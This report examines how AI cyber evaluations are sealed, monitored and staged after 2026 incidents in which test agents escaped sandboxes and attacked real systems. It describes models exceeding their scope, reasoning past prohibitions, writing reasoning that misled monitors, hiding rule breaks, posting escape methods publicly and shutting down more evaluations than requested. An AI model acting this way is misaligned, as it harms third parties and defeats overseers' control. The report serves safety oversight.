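The runs were not independent. Agents in AISI's exercise reused accounts that earlier agents had left, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined one attack. If 122 connected runs gave only as much information as 20 independent ones, an incident rate of up to 14 per cent would still be possible even if no incidents occurred.

Runs that never communicate can still share a faulty set-up, so ten thousand runs in one sandbox test its configuration only once. Anthropic's July count has a related problem. Four of its six runs attacked the same company in the same evaluation, so they could reasonably count as one incident, which would reduce the total to three. Counting six gives a plausible range for the rate of one in 64,000 to one in 11,000, while counting three gives one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. If most of the runs searched were sealed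 off from the internet, the rate among the open ones was much higher.

A rate measured on one model is also a poor guide to the next model's rate. In Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action more than twice as often as Mythos 5.1. An average over several models could understate the risk from the one most likely to cause harm.

Testers can count only the incidents they notice. If they notice only half, the true rate could be almost 5 per cent even after 122 runs with no recorded incidents. The incidents they miss may also not be random. Mythos 5's written reasoning misled some of Anthropic's monitors, so those monitors would have missed the kind of incident that worries the company most.

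Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, and it is hard to know in which direction. A model that thinks someone is grading its conduct may behave better. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 about its run, it admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see the answer. But a model that thinks its targets are fake may be more willing to attack them, so a test could also overstate the danger. AISI is still not certain when its agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

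## How evaluation environments are sealed and watched

An incident rate measured on one model may not hold for the next, so testers who want a firmer boundary have to limit what any model can reach. Most changes that AI developers and government bodies have announced since July 2026 are meant to limit access in this way, or to stop a run quickly when the limits fail.

Anthropic had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In April it began a company-wide effort to harden its systems, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. But Anthropic concedes that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Most of the teams had met their goals by early summer, before the company knew about the incidents, although ITPro's *Anthropic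 resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the reassignment of engineers as news.

### Isolation and indirect routes

AISI offers other testers a sandboxing toolkit that classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools a model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from taking over the machine that runs the sandbox, and network isolation controls what the model can contact. A sandbox can be strong on one axis and weak on another. In AISI's July exercise, virtual machines kept the agents away from the institute's other systems, but the agents could still contact strangers on the internet.

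Anthropic now wants all cyber evaluations to run in a hardened sandbox, without internet access by default. The sandbox should connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside, where the agent cannot take them. This closes the pathway that the people responsible for Irregular's tests had missed.

Blocking direct internet access was not enough at OpenAI, where the agents got out through a shared package service. OpenAI has since removed that service from the environment where its evaluations run. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that high-risk tests can reach, and its new rules forbid both direct and indirect internet access. The fences on Wardang Island had a similar weakness, because they stopped rabbits but not flies.

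Removing a service is a stronger measure than repairing it, because repairs can leave undiscovered flaws. In early July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, and the agents found another. But agents still need software and reference material. OpenAI's plan lets some high-risk tests use a service that supplies cached internet content. In May, agents used a service of this kind to create files on Hugging Face, so a cache protects outsiders only if agents cannot also send data through it.

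OpenAI has also added a second, independent layer of network control, so one layer restricts the sandbox and the other restricts the computing cluster around it. Further controls are meant to prevent a service that agents have taken over from loosening its own limits. If each layer fails in one test in 100 and the failures are independent, both layers fail together in one test in 10,000. But if a single mistake also disables both layers in one test in 1,000, the total rises to about 11 in 10,000. Most of that risk comes from the shared mistake, which could be a misunderstanding among the staff who configure both layers. Bravo's three safety margins failed together because of a shared mistake of this kind.

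Passwords and keys are another indirect route, because an agent that finds one can enter a system without breaking anything. The Australian guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. However, agents can share a key within minutes.

There is some evidence that isolation works. Anthropic searched transcripts from its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model inside its sandbox tooling broke through the boundary to reach something forbidden. It also found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in outside. This suggests that the barrier is strong but that the people setting it up make mistakes. The strength of this evidence depends on how many runs the search covered and how hard the models were trying to get out. OpenAI's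 plan mostly describes what its new controls are intended to do, which is not yet evidence that they would hold against agents like those of July.

### Scope as an instruction

Anthropic also wants testers to state the permitted targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt. They should phrase these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

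If testers tell a model it is offline when it isn't, the model can reason that any website it reaches must be part of the simulation, so the false claim helps to justify the attack. Models may be especially ready to accept this claim because, as Anthropic points out, many of their training environments are simulations. An instruction not to use the internet, by contrast, still applies if someone has left the connection open.

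This measure has no real equivalent in the nuclear and biological tests. It corrects a mistake specific to AI tests, in which the testers passed their own false belief on to the model.

The best evidence for a written scope comes from Opus 4.7, which stopped all activity against the real company when researchers added an explicit prohibition. Other experiments suggest why. In replays of key moments, the model questioned in its reasoning who owned the site or whether it had permission only 1.5 per cent of the time. When researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75 per cent of cases. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. It could work out the right answer but hardly ever raised the question itself, which a written scope does at the start.

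However, models don't always follow instructions about scope. Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder about scope within a few turns. In simulated stress tests, some Claude models recognised a prohibition but argued that it didn't apply. One reasoned that "publishing a package to a registry isn't really 'attacking' the registry". Agents in AISI's exercise also went outside their written scope, though that scope was incomplete. AISI concluded that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". That seems right, so a clear scope is useful alongside a sealed sandbox but is a poor replacement for one.

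### Monitoring that can stop a run

A written scope also helps people monitor the test. Ordinary security software flags the attacks the test calls for. Irregular adds that most such software protects an organisation from outsiders, while few tools protect outsiders from an organisation's own agents. A monitor given the scope can ignore an attack on the simulated target and respond to an attack on anything else.

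Anthropic has built a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into acceptable and unacceptable, to monitor its internal evaluations. When it detects aggressive probing of the sandbox, an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI has also introduced real-time monitoring. OpenAI has systems that read its models' written reasoning and actions. These mostly covered internal coding work, and OpenAI is now extending them to evaluations and training. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying.

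These changes address two of the recurring errors: learning about a problem late or from outsiders, as OpenAI did in July, and continuing after seeing a warning, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June. If a monitor ends the run automatically, nobody has to recognise the danger during a working day, though someone still has to decide whether to restart.

Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, to see which would have caught them. The percentages are the share of the model's turns or actions that each monitor would have flagged or blocked.

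| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber filters on released models | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode in Claude Code, which checks actions before they run | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged, but only because the model wrote about the harm |
| New live monitor for sandbox escapes | Reliably caught | Reliably caught | Reliably caught |

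The filters on released models would have ended every run almost immediately. But they react to the test instructions themselves, so they would also block a properly contained evaluation. That is why Anthropic does not use them in cyber tests.

Auto mode did well on two incidents and badly on the third, the research model's run. It is instructed to allow intended capture-the-flag activity, and that run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after being blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Anthropic saw only simple variations and thinks auto mode would have been broadly successful, but did not test how often Mythos 5 would eventually get through. The new live monitor gives a persistent model fewer attempts because it ends the task at the first serious alert.

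The offline monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 run, Anthropic's most serious incident, because the model's reasoning was misleading. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor helped with that run but not with the research model's incident, where the monitor flagged nothing from the actions alone. It flagged that incident only when it could read the reasoning, in which the model had recognised the harm. Neither version of the monitor would have caught both incidents. Anthropic says it will make its offline monitoring more robust to biased reasoning, and in the meantime runs an additional monitor aimed at incidents like these.

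The result for the live monitor is the most encouraging, but Anthropic built that monitor after finding the incidents. The result therefore shows that the same behaviour would probably not succeed again, but it is much weaker evidence about behaviour nobody has seen. The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim about its own monitors. Agents might also falsify the records a monitor reads, though OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors receive.

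The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and a US Commerce Department centre that works on AI standards have warned against relying solely on AI systems to watch other AI systems, Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. They recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone depends on them. They also tell testers to search their systems for hidden communication between agents and for anything agents have left behind. OpenAI did not do this search thoroughly enough before it restarted its tests in July.

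The advice on monitoring will be hard to follow. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems for monitoring because there is too much data for people to read. Irregular considers human review insufficient but still necessary. People mostly see only what an AI monitor flags, so they might never read a run like that of Mythos 5. Later reports from OpenAI and METR show that gaps remained after July.

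### Conditions for outside testers

Anthropic resumed external cyber evaluations in August under new conditions. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a sealed sandbox, an explicit scope, pre-test checks, and continuous monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run leaves its scope, the monitor should end it and alert a person. Anthropic says it follows the same practices itself.

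The conditions would make a misunderstanding like the one with Irregular much less likely, but they still depend on testers doing what they agreed to do. The panel that reviewed nuclear tests in Nevada had a similar weakness, because it trusted field crews to build what the plan described.

The conditions also don't cover the risk from partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards for purposes other than evaluation. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing separate practices for these partners.

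Irregular has also announced that it is expanding human review of what models do during tests and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It wants to recheck the fictional names in its scenarios before each run, because someone may register a matching website after the scenario is written, and the name may then belong to a real company. Rechecking would help Irregular avoid relying on a boundary that was safe when the scenario was written but no longer is.

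OpenAI's response is less specific, covering the right subjects but setting no conditions. On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of its approach to third-party testing. The review would consider how to identify higher-risk evaluations, agree on scope, assess requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and set expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and stopping. OpenAI also said it would bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers.

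The advice governments have published so far is not binding. Johnson describes the American guidance as the most detailed the federal government has issued on securing test sandboxes. It encourages companies to let independent auditors assess their controls. Critics think OpenAI and Anthropic already depend too much on a small group of little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they do not use established security firms. The Australian guidance followed in November. In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes work with industry on practices that could later inform formal standards, but the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

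The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, seems to have moved more slowly. In early September, its *Publications* page listed nothing about containing evaluations that was issued after the July incidents. The Forum's brief on security practices for AI agents dates from June.

The strictest published rules for outside testers are therefore the ones that a developer attaches to its own models. Testers have a strong reason to comply, since they need access to the models. The rules also give the developer a say in how realistic the tests can be and who runs them. ITPro has reported that Anthropic apparently withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time the institute was left out of testing an Anthropic model before release.

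### What a sealed test can miss

A model in a sealed sandbox lacks the internet access an attacker would have. Irregular argues that some scenarios "lose fidelity" without controlled internet access, which defeats the purpose of measuring what an attacker could do with the model. An agent with a connection can look up documentation, download a tool or rent a server, so a test that rules these out may give the model a lower score than it would earn with internet access.

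Sealing a test makes it safer, but it may make later decisions worse if people read a low score as the most the model can do. A developer could release the model with too little protection, or the next team of testers could choose a sandbox suited to a weaker model. Underestimating the source was also one of the errors at Bravo.

Irregular does not say how much lower the scores would be, and the drop probably varies widely between tasks. Scores may drop only a little on a task that depends on studying a single program, but they could drop much more on one that imitates a long campaign against a company, with research on its staff and suppliers.

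Although sealed tests can understate a model's skill, tests with an open connection can overstate it, which somewhat weakens the case for allowing one. OpenAI found that most of the cheating it sees from its models involves finding answers on public websites or in past versions of a project. A model that looks up the solution gets credit for a skill it has not shown. Agents can also build on one another's work, as some of AISI's did, so their runs no longer measure what one agent could do alone.

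OpenAI's cached service is one option between the two. Another is the fine-grained network controls that AISI is building into its cyber ranges, which should let an agent fetch the tools it needs without contacting anyone else. These controls preserve some of the realism, but their designers have to predict what a capable attacker would want to use, and they might miss something an agent would have found.

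AISI now says that internet access must be "actively justified rather than a default", in response to its failure to revisit a judgement made for earlier models. Having to justify the connection each time gives staff a chance to check whether that judgement still holds for the new model. The rule would be weaker if staff began filling in the justification the same way every time, as tends to happen when nothing has gone wrong for a while.

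Caution has also delayed AISI's work. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it made the three changes it had promised, to internet access, real-time monitoring and evaluation design. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, with more security work still to do. For about two months, a public body responsible for measuring these risks could not run its most informative tests. That was a real loss, though a smaller one than another attack on a third party's software would have been.

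Anthropic also allows exceptions to its ban on internet access. When an outside tester needs a connection for an unreleased model, the two organisations are to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a test run that goes beyond its scope. The most realistic tests will therefore depend heavily on live monitoring. Most of the public evidence that such monitoring works comes from incidents its designers had already studied.

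## In what order to run dangerous tests, and who can stop them

Testers who are unsure of a sandbox or a monitor can run their tests in order of increasing hazard and decide at each step whether to continue. The early tests give them some of the information about the model's strength that they lacked when they drew the first boundary. But this approach works only if the danger becomes apparent early enough, and if somebody is able and willing to stop the testing when it does.

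### Checks before the first run

Before outside testers run a cyber evaluation on an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to confirm that the task is solvable in principle, because agents given an impossible task often look for another way to complete it. It also asks them to first have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox.

Designers can easily confirm that a task is solvable if they have a working solution. This is harder for a benchmark like ExploitGym, where nobody could be sure which unsolved tasks had solutions. Dropping every unsolved task would make the test safer but would also remove the tasks that measure the limit of a model's ability.

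A task can also become impossible after the check, as happened in two of Anthropic's four incidents at Irregular. So testers need to keep checking during long runs, or give the model a working way to quit.

In the sandbox check, the model first looks for flaws in the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The sandbox has no internet connection and ideally sits inside a second sandbox, so a model that escapes the first is still inside the second.

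Anthropic recommends running many supervised escape attempts, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. If a model finds a way out once in 1,000 runs, twenty supervised attempts would have about a 2 per cent chance of revealing the weakness, while an evaluation of 5,000 runs would have a better than 99 per cent chance of at least one escape. A model that is trying to escape should find a gap more often than one doing another task, so supervised attempts are more likely to reveal a weakness than these figures imply. They could still miss a gap that agents would find only by working together.

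### The Mythos Preview escape test

Anthropic had already run a supervised escape test on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model's April 2026 system card, which covers its abilities and risks, describes the test. A simulated user told the model to try to escape a secured sandbox and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The sandbox was supposed to reach only a few predetermined services, but the model gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher, who was in a park at the time.

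Up to that point, the model had done what it was told. It then posted details of its method, without being asked, on several public but hard-to-find websites. Anthropic interprets this as an effort to demonstrate success.

The escape was a useful result because it showed that this kind of sandbox was too weak for this model. The posts, however, were a failure of the test's own boundary. By Anthropic's description, the instructions told the model to get out and make contact but did not tell it to stop there. The checks Anthropic published in August include an instruction to stop, and the second sandbox would let a model succeed without reaching the real internet.

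The test also had an outer limit that apparently held. The sandbox was separate from the machine that ran the model and stored its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic writes that the model did not show it could reach those weights or any internal system.

Mythos Preview went through another new stage before Anthropic's employees could use it as an agent. For 24 hours, the company limited the first usable version to a small group of testers, who ran about a dozen quick assessments. For example, they replayed a week of real coding requests and pressed the model to steal its own weights, but it refused. They found no evidence of coherent harmful goals, and research leaders approved wider internal use.

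The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that approval. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations that anyone was running.

Part of the problem was that many of the worst behaviours are rare. Early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, so the testers would have needed at least 300,000 interactions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this once. The automated tests also could not convincingly imitate very long sessions. More time would have helped with the rare behaviours, but however long the stage lasts, restricting a model to a few people limits the variety of situations in which they see it as well as the harm it can do.

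### When earlier results stop applying

A new model can be more dangerous than an older one even if it behaves better. Mythos Preview seemed to pose less risk than the older Opus 4.6 on every assessment that separated a model's inclinations from its abilities. It still caused serious incidents, because it could do more and people gave it new kinds of work. In about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Good behaviour in those cases is weaker evidence of how it will behave later.

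Testers can sometimes reuse old results by showing that two versions of a model are similar enough. Anthropic ran its slower biology trials on an earlier version of Mythos Preview, then used automated tests to check that the two versions had comparable abilities. This is a reasonable shortcut, but the automated tests can't reveal a difference if both versions score near the maximum, and Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of Anthropic's objectively scored tests.

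The same model can produce a different result in a longer run. In the most serious incident at Irregular, Mythos 5 published its harmful package at about step 1,400, so a 500-step trial run would not have revealed this behavior.

The number of agents matters too. If OpenAI had run one agent at a time and cleared the package service after each run, an agent's note asking for help would have gone unanswered. With many agents, such notes grew into a message board. Harmless single-agent runs are therefore poor evidence of how thousands of agents sharing a service will behave. Navy scientists had a similar problem before Castle Bravo, when they estimated its fallout by scaling up from a 1.1-kiloton explosion.

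A cautious tester would change only one of these conditions at a time and repeat the escape check after each change. Anthropic's published checks partly achieve this, because the model under test must do the probing. But they don't limit how quickly testers may lengthen runs or add agents.

OpenAI has applied the same reasoning to training. In mid-August it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and the model's behaviour, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). But small runs may miss problems that develop with more training. OpenAI had found that its research model probed its surroundings more often as training went on.

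### Measuring a danger without the dangerous thing

Some dangers are too great to test directly at any stage. Testers cannot have people make a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps them, so they measure something safer that involves similar skills.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The novices attempted a core set of tasks from dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. Choosing these tasks was a safety measure, because the researchers could measure relevant skills without anyone making a weapon. They registered their design in advance and fixed their statistical plan before they learned which participants had used AI. Independent assessors judged the results.

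Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether novices completed the core tasks. This is somewhat reassuring, and better evidence than most earlier hands-on studies provided, since those had at most ten participants, were short, or both. But a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. If the novices were in two equal groups and 10 per cent of those without AI succeeded, AI would have had to raise the success rate to about 27 per cent for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

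The trial also shows that the choice of substitute can change a developer's conclusion. Hong and colleagues note that frontier models already outperform experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. From those tests alone, a developer might conclude that the models would greatly help novices, but from the trial alone it might conclude that they would not. The trial seems closer to the real danger, because novices may not know what to ask or may be unable to follow the advice.

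Even so, it can't show how much a model would help a trained biologist, or whether a group could combine separate skills into a complete weapons project. It also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. Anthropic addressed some of these gaps with Mythos Preview by having biology PhD graduates construct catastrophic scenarios, which experts then judged for feasibility. The participants were more skilled and the model was newer, but they produced a written plan instead of doing laboratory work.

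Substitution is also possible in cyber tests. When Anthropic simulated parts of the Hugging Face incident, another AI model made up the result of every command, so the agent's commands could not affect a real system. Containment was close to perfect, but the results might not match what a real network would return. Such a test can show that a model will attempt an attack, but it is weaker evidence that the attack would work.

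### Restarting after a stop

Staging also applies when testers restart work after an incident. OpenAI restarted hastily in early July but was more careful after it learned of the Hugging Face intrusion. It paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting that work resume.

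Some work needed further changes before it could restart, and many tasks involving Astra or cybersecurity were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research, which makes sense because later decisions depend on it. It also kept ExploitGym off and did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber evaluations to restart.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and restarted most of them with a new monitor. Some could not restart until a person had reviewed them. Such reviews can fail, as they did after an earlier pause. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in over 10 per cent of them, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. It later discovered that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments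 in use longer than they should have been.

### Who can stop a test

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue although they had traced suspicious network activity to its agents. The company has since changed its rule for the most serious alerts. Its safety, security and research teams now have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

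A pause should come within about an hour of detection, including the time OpenAI needs to send the alert, which is much faster than on 19 July. That would have been soon enough to interrupt the Hugging Face intrusion, but only if a monitor had noticed the agents. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert.

It is less clear who can overrule the people on duty. In its August report, OpenAI promised to clarify who may pause work and who may approve a restart. An internal group of safety leaders advises the company's leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety. At Anthropic, research leaders decided whether Mythos Preview could pass its 24-hour stage. Under these arrangements, the people who decide know the models well, but their organisation loses time and money when work stops. OpenAI says its stricter security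 caused great cost and delay, and that monitoring a model alone adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run it.

Companies can also reach different conclusions about similar risks. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August, as OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Both judgements may have been right, since the models and safeguards differed, but no outside body was responsible for checking.

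The panel that reviewed nuclear tests after Baneberry was formally only an adviser, but a laboratory could not approve its own test. An AI panel could not copy its procedure exactly, because the nuclear panel had months to consider each plan and Irregular often has only days to finish its tests. An independent AI panel could more realistically approve a stage of testing, such as the first cyber evaluation of a new model or the first use of a live internet connection. People on duty would still need the power to end a run, because no panel could meet within 30 minutes.

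Some people close to Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that the present arrangements are enough. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

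The sources are anonymous, and their number doesn't show how common these views are among staff. But if they are right about containment, keeping a model inside the company is not a safe early stage. Anthropic's spokesperson partly agreed, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

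The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for monitors. A rule that depends on an alert would then never be triggered. OpenAI's new system partly allows for this by starting with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning.

### Legal duties

According to Bailey's article about the Hugging Face intrusion, the reporting rules in California's and New York's AI laws would not have covered it. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the federal government shut down an AI system.

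The proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems and to report certain incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company could appeal, but asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

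However, the bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses. The exemption could cover most of the 2026 incidents, including the one that preceded the bill. A lawyer might argue that the agents had left the test when they reached Hugging Face, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the outcome would be uncertain.

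The research model behind much of the attack might fall outside the bill anyway, because the bill applies to companies that offer the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this could also exclude a newly released model, which has no revenue from the previous year. Homeland Security could change which companies and systems the bill covers, but the bill doesn't let it change the exemption for tests.

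Some exemption makes sense because testers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown or deceiving a monitor, and a duty to report every time they succeed would punish them for finding problems. A narrower exemption could cover only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment. Even then, the government could act only after an incident, whereas officials in Nevada had to approve each nuclear test beforehand.

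In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins in January.

Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, proposes audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Audits could find a weak sandbox or an unclear stop rule before an incident, which the shutdown power could not do. But the original bill would also bar states from adding their own substantive requirements on audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would keep stricter state laws, though Broadband Breakfast found no revised bill text.
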